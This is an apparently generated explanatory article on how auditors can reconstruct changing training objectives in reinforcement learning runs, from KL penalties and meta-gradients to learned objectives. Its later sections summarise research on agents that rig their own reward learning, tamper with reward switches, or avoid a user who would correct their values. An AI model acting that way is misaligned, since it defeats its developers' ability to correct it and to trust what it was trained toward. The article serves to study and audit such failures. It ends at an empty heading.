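# Auditing training objectives that change during reinforcement learning runs

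## What a training objective consists of, and how it can change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training code adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies now use this method to train language models to write software and carry out office work. The scoring procedure and the settings around it often change during a run, sometimes because developers planned the change and sometimes by accident. Auditing such a run means working out afterwards what the training code rewarded at each point and what the model learned as a result.

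### Policy, rollout, reward, return and update

The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026). A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task. The reward function assigns each rollout a number. It can be a short program that compares an answer with the known solution, a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer), or a judging model that applies a list of written criteria, called a rubric.

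A long task may yield rewards at many points. Training then aims to increase their discounted sum, the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, trades off immediate against future rewards (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*). A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.003 per cent at γ = 0.9, where the objective gives the policy almost no incentive to pursue it.

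The update is the change to the policy's parameters that follows each batch of scored rollouts. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large example, in which the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts at every step, or about 25,000 rollouts. The code compares each attempt's score with the average for its group of 16. Suppose four attempts pass a test and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, and the next step starts from the updated policy.

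### The other parts of the objective

The training objective is everything that determines which behaviour training reinforces, and the reward function is only one part of it. Even a simple reward function usually has several weighted terms. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, gives a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure, deducts 0.5 for an invalid action, and applies a length penalty that grows from 0 at half the maximum length to 1 at the maximum. If the invalid-action penalty were raised from 0.5 to 5, the list of terms would not change, but the policy would have a much stronger incentive to avoid risky moves.

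Language-model training commonly adds a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. They used β = 0.1 for news summaries. At that setting, an answer that training has made a hundred times likelier loses about 0.46 points, on a scale where the reward model's scores for the reference model's answers have a standard deviation of 1. The average of this penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

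The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the KL penalty: a policy that maximises only a learned score may exploit the errors in that score. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style and nothing else in the objective covered those qualities. The penalty's coefficient also matters a good deal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results with human raters, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

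An entropy term rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, so that it does not settle on one behavior too early. According to *TRE* (2026), a mild entropy term helps when answers are short and does harm as they grow longer. The length term in the *MiMo-V2.6* code deducts reward from a successful attempt when it is much longer than other successful attempts at the same prompt. The formula stays fixed, but an answer of a given length may avoid the deduction early in the run and receive it later, once the other successful attempts have become shorter.

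The task mix is also part of the objective. Xiaomi gave 68 per cent of its tasks to coding, 13 per cent to aesthetic design, 12 per cent to general tool use, 4 per cent to cybersecurity and 3 per cent to context following. The strongest evidence that the mix matters comes from Clay and colleagues, who trained models with random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, these rewards could improve performance if the model already tended to give the right answer, because they then reinforced the right answer most often. On a broad set of prompts, the same rewards made the model's output more erratic and degraded its abilities.

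The last part of the objective is the grader, the program or model that scores rollouts in a given environment, including its test files, prompts and code. For some of its coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies a test result of 0 or 1 by two rubric scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for the way the agent worked. A solution that passes the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.5 on the rubrics gets a reward of 0.4, and one that fails gets 0. Editing a rubric or replacing the model that applies it would change the reward without changing any numerical setting.

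### The objective state

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the update of a learning system as θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η). Here θ stands for the parameters of the network, τ for a stretch of experience, and η for settings of the return such as the discount. Designers normally choose those settings by hand and hold them fixed, whereas Xu and colleagues had the training code adjust them during the run. If η covers every part of the objective, and a subscript marks the training step, the update reads

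θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + update(rolloutsₜ, ηₜ)

and ηₜ is the objective state: the full setting of the training objective at step t. An objective change is any difference between the objective states at two steps of a run, planned or not.

Deciding what to include in ηₜ takes some judgement. The learning rate can be left out because it scales all behaviour alike. Clipping bounds have a better claim to inclusion. In *MiMo-V2.6*, they exclude a token from the update when its probability has shifted too far since the rollout, and the bounds for well-scored and badly scored rollouts change separately during the run. When the policy's output becomes too uniform, the team widens the bounds for good rollouts and narrows those for bad ones. This changes how strongly training reinforces good rollouts and penalises bad ones, so an auditor would want the bounds on record.

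Timing also complicates the notation, because the objective that acts at step t can be a mixture of several versions. A batch can contain rollouts from earlier versions of the policy, and systems that store experience for reuse may hold scores from an earlier objective. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a set-up in which a language model reissues reward weights during training. An experience stored at episode 1,000 carries a reward computed with that episode's weights, and the learner may reuse it at episode 5,000, when other weights apply. The adjustable part of the reward was only about 5 per cent as large as the basic reward, yet the paper attributes the failure of training to the changing weights.

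### Where changes come from

Some changes follow a fixed schedule. *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a toy problem in which a cart balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 whenever the pole's angle is within a set interval. The interval shifts steadily during training from (−0.2095, 0.06) to (−0.06, 0.2095), so an angle of −0.1 earns the reward at the start but not at the end. Anyone with the formula for the schedule can compute the objective at any step.

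An automatic rule reacts to measurements instead. Because runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, Ziegler and colleagues let the code adjust β in some experiments:

eₜ = clip((KLₜ − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)
βₜ₊₁ = βₜ(1 + 0.1eₜ)

For texts with positive sentiment, the target was a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A divergence of 12 nats or more raises the penalty by 2 per cent, and one of 8 or less lowers it by 2 per cent. Other rules work question by question. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) applies a length penalty to a question only while the policy's accuracy on it exceeds the historical estimate. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method that scales the penalty by difficulty, estimated from the share of attempts that succeed.

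The objective also changes when one of its learned components changes. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times as new human ratings came in, so the policy was trained against 20 reward models in succession. Each retraining started from the reference model with a fresh final layer. Their schedule for collecting labels put about half of the retrainings in the first 30 per cent of the run. The objective also changes in this way when agents learn their own return through meta-gradients, or when a judging model's rubric evolves.

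Changes that people make during a run are harder to reconstruct. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, trained over ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the game environment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the successful major changes with dates and iteration numbers, which is more than many projects publish. But the list omits minor changes, and the paper's example of a minor change is an improvement to partial reward weights, the kind of change that matters most in an audit of the objective. The team also estimated the run's computing use from a simplified history rather than a record of every change and crash.

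The remaining changes are errors. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the outputs that the reward model scored lowest. Other faults can be much harder to notice. For part of Xiaomi's coding tasks, a grader ranks the passing solutions by quality, and when its output is unusable, the code falls back on the unadjusted scores. This fallback is sensible, but it removes quality from the objective for those rollouts while training continues normally.

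The classes overlap in practice. *MiMo-V2.6* states when the clipping bounds widen or narrow, but its description could apply to a controller in the code or to an engineer adjusting the bounds while watching a graph. The two cases require different evidence, because an auditor can rerun a controller on saved measurements but has to ask an engineer for the reasons behind a change.

### Intended objective, applied objective, learned goal

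Suppose a woman wants her young dog to stay calm when visitors come, so she gives it a biscuit whenever it sits within ten seconds of the doorbell. She keeps the biscuits in her green coat, and the dog learns to sit in front of the coat. The intended objective is calm around visitors, the applied objective is sitting soon after the bell, and the learned goal is being near the coat. For weeks nobody can tell the three apart, because they all produce the same behavior. Then the coat goes to the cleaner's, and the dog jumps at the next guest. If her son starts giving biscuits for a raised paw, the applied objective changes but the intended one does not, and the dog's learned goal may or may not change.

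In a training run, the intended objective is what the developers want, the applied objective is what the code computes, and the learned goal is what the policy has come to pursue. Developers may deliberately make the applied objective differ from the intended one. For example, the Dota 2 team wanted to win games against professionals, but the reward also counted resources collected and characters killed, and Berner and colleagues considered these signals important for successful training.

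When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise text, they asked labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but gave them no instruction about copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 and 84 per cent of comparisons, respectively. The researchers concluded that the quality they had wanted the model to learn differed from what the labelers had evaluated, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The goal the policy learned is less certain. It skipped greetings and other preambles, which might suggest some sense of what matters in a text, but the model also skipped them before any fine-tuning.

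### The auditor's four questions

An auditor who comes to a finished run needs to know:

1. What was the objective at step t?
2. Who or what changed it, and why?
3. How far has it moved?
4. What did the model learn from it?

Objective drift is the accumulated distance of the applied objective from a documented reference version. Goal drift is a change in what the model has learned to pursue, which can occur even when the objective does not change.

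An auditor is most likely to receive the final configuration, which lists the settings in force when the run ended. This may be enough to recover the objective at every step of a run with a fixed schedule, but it is not enough for an adaptive run. For Ziegler and colleagues' controller, the file might contain the target of 10 nats, the factor of 0.1 and perhaps the last value of β. The value of β halfway through the run depends on every KL reading up to that point, and those readings depend on which texts the policy happened to produce. If a person edited a weight, the file contains the new number but not the old one, the editor's name or the reason. Nor can an auditor use the file to work out how much β changed during the run, since it may have doubled and then returned to its starting value.

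Nor can the auditor infer from the file what the model learned. The final policy is the sum of all the updates,

θ_T = θ₀ + Σ update(rolloutsₜ, ηₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1

and the file describes the objective only as it stood at the end. Gilbert and colleagues made a related point about model cards, the short documents that describe a released model: even a series of them would not be a sufficient basis for accountability in a system that keeps changing. A complete history of ηₜ would settle what the code rewarded and when. It would still leave the learned goal open, because different goals can earn the same rewards throughout training, and to separate them someone has to test the model in situations where they lead to different behaviour.

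## From 2018: agents that adjust or learn their own objective

In 2018, Xu and colleagues at DeepMind built agents whose training code adjusts two numbers in the objective at every update. By 2025, researchers there had replaced most of the hand-written learning rule with a neural network. The experiments used video games and other simulated tasks, where researchers can compare scores across many runs.

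### How a meta-gradient works

The two numbers are settings of the return. One is the discount γ. The other, the bootstrapping parameter λ, determines how much the return relies on rewards that the agent actually received and how much on the value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. In symbols, with r for a reward, s for a situation and v for the value estimate:

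gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λgₜ₊₁]

At λ = 0, the code takes the next reward and uses an estimate for everything after it. At λ = 1, it adds up the recorded rewards until the recording ends. Here η stands for the pair {γ, λ}.

Each round of training starts with the ordinary update, θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η), here called the inner update. It makes actions more likely if their return exceeded the value estimate, moves the estimate towards the return, and adds an entropy term. The return is calculated using γ and λ, so the new weights θ′ depend on them.

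The code then tests the new weights on a different stretch of experience, τ′. The measure it uses is the outer objective, J′(τ′, θ′, η′), which is the return computed with reference settings η′. The chain rule connects this result to the settings used in the inner update:

∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dη)

The first factor is how outer performance would change if the new weights moved slightly. The second is how the new weights would have changed if γ or λ had been slightly different during the update. Their product is the meta-gradient, and the code moves η slightly in the direction that improves J′.

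The second factor is expensive to compute exactly, because the old weights θ also depended on earlier values of η:

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + ∂f/∂η

The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues replaced the whole expression with a running trace, z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η, where μ lies between 0 and 1. In their Atari runs they set μ to 0, which leaves only the direct effect of η on the latest update. Training then processed about 13,000 steps of play a second, compared with 20,000 for the same system without meta-gradients.

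Because of the shortcut, the rule doesn't count a setting's benefits if they appear many updates later. *One Step at a Time* (2021) studies an alternative that holds η constant for n inner updates and then differentiates through all of them. Both versions require only that the update be differentiable in η, so the same derivation could apply to the weights on a language model's reward terms.

### The fixed reference in the outer objective

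The reference settings γ′ and λ′, the formula for the outer objective, the game's own rewards and the learning rate for η all stay constant for the whole run. Together they are the standard used to evaluate every change to the training objective, so an auditor would want them first. They are also relevant to whether a learner has an incentive to influence its own objective.

Part of the outer objective changes during training. The Atari agents learned from stretches of 20 steps, much shorter than most games, so the outer return uses the network's own value estimate in place of the rewards after each stretch. At γ′ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of about 0.82 in the return from the first step. To reconstruct the outer objective at a given point in training, an auditor therefore needs the value function from that point as well as the constants.

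### A preference that reverses while the rewards stay the same

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after three steps. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 2γ³. When γ = 0.7, that is about 0.69, so training reinforces taking the immediate reward. When γ = 0.9, it is about 1.46, so training reinforces waiting. The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.794. If γ rose from 0.7 to 0.9 during a run, an auditor who examined only the reward function would miss the reversal, because the two rewards would not have changed.

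A meta-gradient can carry a run past this point without any human decision. Let the agent start with an even chance of waiting and γ = 0.7, and let γ′ be 0.99, which makes waiting worth 1.94 in the outer objective. Write the probability of waiting as p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and use exact averages with a step size of 1 for θ and 0.1 for γ. The first round goes as follows:

1. The inner update changes θ by p(1 − p)(2γ³ − 1) = −0.08, so waiting becomes less likely.
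2. The derivative of that change with respect to γ is p(1 − p) × 6γ² = 0.74. A higher γ would have pushed the agent away from waiting less strongly.
3. The outer objective favours waiting, and its derivative with respect to the new θ is 0.23.
4. The product, 0.17, raises γ from 0.700 to 0.717.

Over four more rounds, γ rises to 0.735, 0.754, 0.774 and just over 0.794. Meanwhile, the probability of waiting falls from 50 to 44 per cent. From the sixth update onwards, training reinforces waiting. If the developers had set γ′ to 0.75, waiting would have been worth only 0.84 in the outer objective, and the same code would have lowered γ instead.

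Changes in λ mainly affect the noise and error in learning, because a given policy would have the same average return at every λ if the value estimates were exact. The discount, by contrast, can change which behaviour is best, but even a low learned discount doesn't always mean that the agent has become short-sighted. In one of Xu and colleagues' toy problems, the states of a ten-step chain alternated between a steady reward of 0.1 and random rewards averaging zero. Each state could have its own discount, and the learned discounts were high for the steady states and low for the noisy ones. The low discounts kept noise out of the predictions, while the outer discount stayed at 1.

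### The Atari results

The main experiment trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. The baseline was IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. Xu and colleagues kept IMPALA's settings and used six of the games to choose the extra settings for meta-learning.

The table gives median scores across the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100. Games began either from positions in human play or after a random series of idle moves. The discount in each column is γ if the code held γ fixed, and γ′ if the code adjusted γ.

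| Settings adjusted in training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4 | 211.9 | 191.8 | 257.1 |
| λ | 156.6 | 214.2 | 185.5 | 246.5 |
| γ | 233.2 | 267.9 | 280.9 | 275.5 |
| γ and λ | 221.6 | 292.9 | 242.6 | 287.6 |

Adjusting γ accounts for most of the gain, and adjusting λ alone lowered the score in two of the four columns. Manually raising the fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 achieved some of the gain, adding 67 points with human starts. The team found 0.995 by trying four fixed discounts on the Atari games and then also used it as γ′. An account of how the objective came about should therefore include this manual search, which preceded the automatic adjustment.

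The paper plots γ beside the score for each game in one experiment, and both γ and λ in another. An auditor can read the value at any point in training from such a curve and check whether it crossed a threshold such as 0.794. The code stores a number x and computes γ = 1/(1 + e^−x) from it, so a log entry of 4.6 means a discount of 0.99.

Because the return keeps changing, value estimates learned under an old γ can be wrong under a new one. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by feeding η into the policy and the value function as an extra input. Without it, an agent that adjusted γ scored only 183 with human starts, below the fixed baseline of 211.9. Training stops adjusting η when the run ends, but the finished policy still takes η as an input, so an auditor can vary η and see whether the agent's choices change. This test is informative only for values close to those the policy received in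 training.

### Loss coefficients that tune themselves

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the method to the weights on the terms of the loss, the quantity that the update reduces:

L = g_p L_policy + g_v L_value + g_e L_entropy

Their code adjusted the three weights along with γ, λ and α, a setting that controls the correction for experience from slightly outdated versions of the policy. At α = 1 the code caps this correction, and lower values loosen the cap. The outer loss had the same terms but used constant weights and a constant discount, which was 0.995 for Atari. It also included a KL penalty to discourage adjustments to η that would change the policy.

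In this design, an auditor can use the outer objective as a reference. Each adjustable weight is a fraction of the corresponding outer weight, starts at 99 per cent of it and can never exceed it. The inner objective therefore starts almost identical to the documented outer one, and any later difference is drift. The plots show the entropy weight on a scale from 0 to 1, but the code multiplies that value by 0.01 before applying it. The ratios between the weights also matter, because halving all three leaves the balance of the objective unchanged, while halving only the entropy weight makes training encourage varied behaviour less.

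The larger version of the agent had three policies on top of a shared network, each with its own six settings. Only the first policy played, and the outer loss applied only to it. The other two served as extra training tasks for the shared network. The median Atari score after 200 million frames was 364 per cent of human level, compared with 243 per cent for the baseline without self-tuning or extra tasks.

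All 18 settings kept adapting during training, often rising and falling in ways that, according to Zahavy and colleagues, nobody could have designed by hand. Some patterns recurred across games. The playing policy's discount settled at the outer value of 0.995, while the other two policies' discounts often fell. The setting α stayed near 1 early on and fell towards the end. The team cautioned that these curves show that the settings adapt, but not that adapting helps. The agents scored higher when the code could tune more settings, which makes a benefit plausible but does not link it to any particular change in a setting.

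In one variant, the team split α into two settings and removed a constraint, α_ρ ≥ α_c, that their proof of stable learning requires. The settings still satisfied it 91.2 per cent of the time, averaged over games, repeated runs and training time. If the log holds the settings at every update, an auditor could plot them and also measure how often they meet any documented limit, such as a minimum penalty.

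### Population-based training

Training code can also adjust an objective without differentiating anything. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many copies of a model at once, each with its own settings. At intervals, the code evaluated each copy on the measure the developers cared about. It replaced a weak copy's weights and settings with those of a stronger one, then perturbed the settings at random or drew new ones before training continued.

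The evaluation measure does not have to be differentiable, so it can be a game score or the quality of a translation. Jaderberg and colleagues give an example with a true score Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²) and two copies that both start at a = b = 0.9. One copy can train only a and the other only b. Each alone gets stuck at about 0.4, because the coordinate it cannot train still subtracts 0.81. A copy can score higher if it takes over the other's progress and then trains the remaining coordinate.

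One reason to prefer meta-gradients to population-based training is that they need less computing time. Xu and colleagues estimated that population-based training would have multiplied their computing time by the size of the population, which was 24 in earlier IMPALA work. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) also notes that population-based training favours copies that are ahead now, which can lead to poor performance later in training.

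Copying complicates an audit because the final model's history can run through several members of the population. Suppose member 7 takes over the weights of member 3 at step 40,000 and later becomes the released model. Before that step, those weights were trained on member 3's objective, so member 7's log alone would give the wrong settings for that period. The auditor needs a family tree that records the time of each copy, the evaluation that triggered it and the random change that followed. The tree shows why a member survived, but there is no derivative to show which of its settings helped.

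### An objective represented by a neural network

Both methods so far adjust settings in a hand-written formula. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) replaces the formula for the return with a neural network. Its system, FRODO, passes a stretch of experience to this network, which outputs a target. The value estimate moves towards this target, which also determines which actions become more likely. Here η means the weights of the target network, which FRODO learns during a single run on a single game.

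The code holds η fixed for five inner updates, evaluates the resulting agent on new experience with a conventional outer loss, and backpropagates the gradient through all five updates. In the Atari runs, the outer loss used V-trace, the standard IMPALA return, which corrects for outdated experience. The team also added a term that penalises the network when its target at one step differs from the next reward plus the discounted target at the following step. A weight of 0.1 on this term sped up learning considerably, while weights of 0 and 1 gave much worse results. The record should include this weight because the term limits which objectives the network is likely to learn.

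Researchers can learn something about such an objective from behaviour, as a test on Catch shows. In this small game, a paddle has to meet a falling pellet. The target network received only three steps of experience at a time, too few for perfect play by looking ahead, yet the agent learned to play perfectly. Xu and colleagues concluded that the network had learned bootstrapping, the use of the agent's own predictions in place of rewards not yet seen. Reading the weights directly would have been much harder, since the network had 256 hidden units and roughly 266,000 weights.

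On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned slowly at first but eventually passed the IMPALA baseline in runs of 16 billion frames, 80 times as long as those of 2018. For eight of the games, the team also measured the average squared difference between the learned target and the V-trace return. The difference changed over time, and in a different way in each game. The two stayed close throughout only in Pong, perhaps because the game needed nothing more complex.

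This measurement shows that the objective has moved away from its reference, but not which behaviour it now favours. Squared differences also grow with the size of the returns, so some of the variation may reflect agents scoring more as they improve. An auditor with saved copies of the target network could learn more by changing its inputs. For example, the auditor could take a recorded stretch of play, add 1 to the reward ten steps after the first, and recompute the target at the start. A conventional return with γ = 0.99 would rise by about 0.90. A much smaller rise would suggest a shorter horizon, but the network's response may depend on the rest of the recording, so the test needs many recordings. Like the scalar settings, the network keeps changing until training ends.

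### A learning rule discovered across many agents

In FRODO, each agent learned its own objective from scratch. In another line of work, many agents share one learned rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a way to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. Its successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

The project website, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes agents that each make some predictions with no assigned meaning. A shared meta-network supplies the loss that trains both these predictions and the policy. It starts with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule. The code then estimates how well agents perform in many environments and uses meta-gradients to improve the shared rule. The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and the second, Disco103, added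 two more collections of environments.

After discovery, developers can freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents. A single published set of weights can then serve for every later run, which changes the auditor's task considerably. Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103 with the training code, and made the discovery process reproducible by making it deterministic and saving its states. Few outsiders would have the computing power to repeat it, however. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure with smaller agents, discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Training new agents with a frozen rule takes much less computation. *GREMLIN* evaluates each of its own rules on agents trained for 4 million steps.

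Oh and colleagues found that the unassigned predictions had come to capture features of upcoming events on moderate timescales, including large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. This gives some idea of what the rule uses, but Luo (2026) points out in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that the published analysis of predictions and bootstrapping concerned Disco57. The released Disco103 still needed to be examined separately.

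Luo's tests show that an objective's state can keep changing after the rule's weights are frozen. Besides its weights, Disco103 has an internal memory that accumulates over an agent's training and affects later updates. Two agents with identical rule weights can therefore receive different updates from the same experience. Luo measured the memory's effect on a larger version of Catch, where the best possible score is 1. Agents scored 0.97 with normal memory, 0.95 when the memory was frozen after 400 updates, and 0.79 when it was reset to zero after every update.

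The memory also helped the rule work with rewards of different sizes. On the standard version of Catch, Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. Agents with normal memory did well across the whole range, while agents whose memory was constantly reset did well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. Memory from a different setting could also hurt performance. A new agent with rewards scaled down to a thousandth was given memory from an agent trained with rewards multiplied by a thousand. It scored 0.53 if the memory could adapt and 0.02 if the code kept restoring the imported memory. These environments are small, and in a simplified version of Breakout the resets did not narrow the range of usable rewards, but the results still show that an auditor needs the saved memory as well as the weights.

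Another way to study a frozen rule is to compare its agents' behaviour with that of agents trained with a known algorithm. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm, in tasks with changing partners. To check whether poorly chosen settings explained the difference, the study tried nine combinations of learning rate and entropy weight over 432 runs. Tuning improved Disco103's results by only 0.001 and 0.016 in two tasks, compared with 0.062 and 0.121 for MAPPO. The paper concludes that the behaviour is intrinsic to the discovered rule. The tuning results make this more plausible, but settings outside those nine combinations could still explain the difference.

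Differences in stored experience can also distort comparisons between learning rules. Luo reversed the effect of the controls in Catch partway through training and compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from a large store of past play. Disco103 at first appeared to recover much better, with an average score after the switch that was 0.516 higher. When Luo gave both algorithms stores of the same size, DQN led by 0.090, and when he emptied the stores at the switch, its lead grew to 0.315. Disco103's original advantage had come from how quickly old experience left the store, so an auditor making such a comparison has to control the stored data too.

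## From 2020: when the learner can influence its own objective

In Xu and colleagues' agents, a fixed outer objective determined which changes to the discount counted as improvements. Many runs have no such anchor. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on human ratings of text that the policy wrote during the run, so the policy's habits affected what people rated and therefore what the next reward model learned. In symbols,

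ηₜ₊₁ = U(ηₜ, dataₜ)

where U is the rule for updating the objective and dataₜ comes from rollouts of the policy θₜ. In such a run, a policy can earn more by doing better under the current objective, but also by producing data that make the next objective easier to satisfy.

### Riggable and influenceable learning processes

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can gain by changing what it learns to value. They describe reward learning as a rule P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function given h, the complete record of the agent's actions and observations.

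The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the record serves only as evidence about those facts. There must then be probabilities P(R | w), one set for each possible world w, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) P(w | h), summed over all worlds w

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction onwards, the agent's choice of policy does not change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

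Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1, because success as a banker is easier. The type of process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
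|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds of banker or doctor | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each with even odds | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child cannot raise the odds that banking is the right career, but which parent the child asks still matters when the parents disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking certainly right and asking him makes it certainly wrong. The facts about that world therefore don't determine whether banking is right until the child chooses whom to ask.

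In the last row, the child chooses the reward function, and asking the mother gives 10 points while asking the father gives 1. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child asks her anyway, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions (10 against 9 under the banker's, and 1 against 0 under the doctor's), so the child has given up reward with certainty.

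The main result is that an agent that plans optimally never makes this kind of sacrifice under an unriggable process, but does make it under any riggable process after some relabelling of the reward functions. The relabelling is a linear change that leaves the rest of the process alone. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that any unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of worlds.

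Despite that equivalence, an unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for the two colours, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

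The team also trained agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, in a small grid version of the career problem. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. Until an agent asked a parent, its reward was an even mixture of the banker's and doctor's rewards. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It walked straight to the money, which scored 4.9 under the mixed reward but −0.1 under the doctor's. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

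The uninfluenceable version defined the right reward function by a counterfactual, as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case walking to the mother. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way if someone can work out what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Such processes include training runs in which developers revise rewards after looking at the policy's output.

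### Evaluating plans by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which agent designs gain nothing by interfering with their rewards. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. An agent tampers with the reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the developers expected the implemented function to match the intended one. It might, for example, rewrite the code or avoid a person who would correct it. To identify tampering, an auditor therefore needs the developers' statement of those conditions as well as the states, actions and rewards.

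The test case is a grid containing rocks, diamonds, a user and two switches. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function pays +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Walking past the user corrects both values, and standing on a switch flips one of them. A standard agent that plans optimally sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

The proposed remedy is to evaluate future states by the reward function in force when the agent chooses its action. At step k, the agent maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

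Σ R(sₜ; ηₜ), with the reward function of each future step
Σ R(sₜ; ηₖ), with the reward function of step k throughout

Flipping a switch no longer makes future rocks or diamonds worth more in the agent's calculation. But the agent's later actions will still follow whatever reward function is in force by then, and its behavior depends on whether it plans for this. An agent that plans for it has a reason to preserve its current reward function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. In the example, it accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds.

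The guarantee for this second design needs two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. The first assumption could fail if other parties can inspect the reward function and cooperate only with agents that have a suitable one. The agent could then gain by changing its reward function.

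Even when the assumptions hold, the remedy of evaluating plans by the current reward function leaves other problems unsolved. An agent can feed false information to an unchanged reward function. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and propose basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, but the reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly. The remedy also does not help if the current reward function was wrong from the start and nobody corrects it.

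### Does training on one episode at a time remove the incentive?

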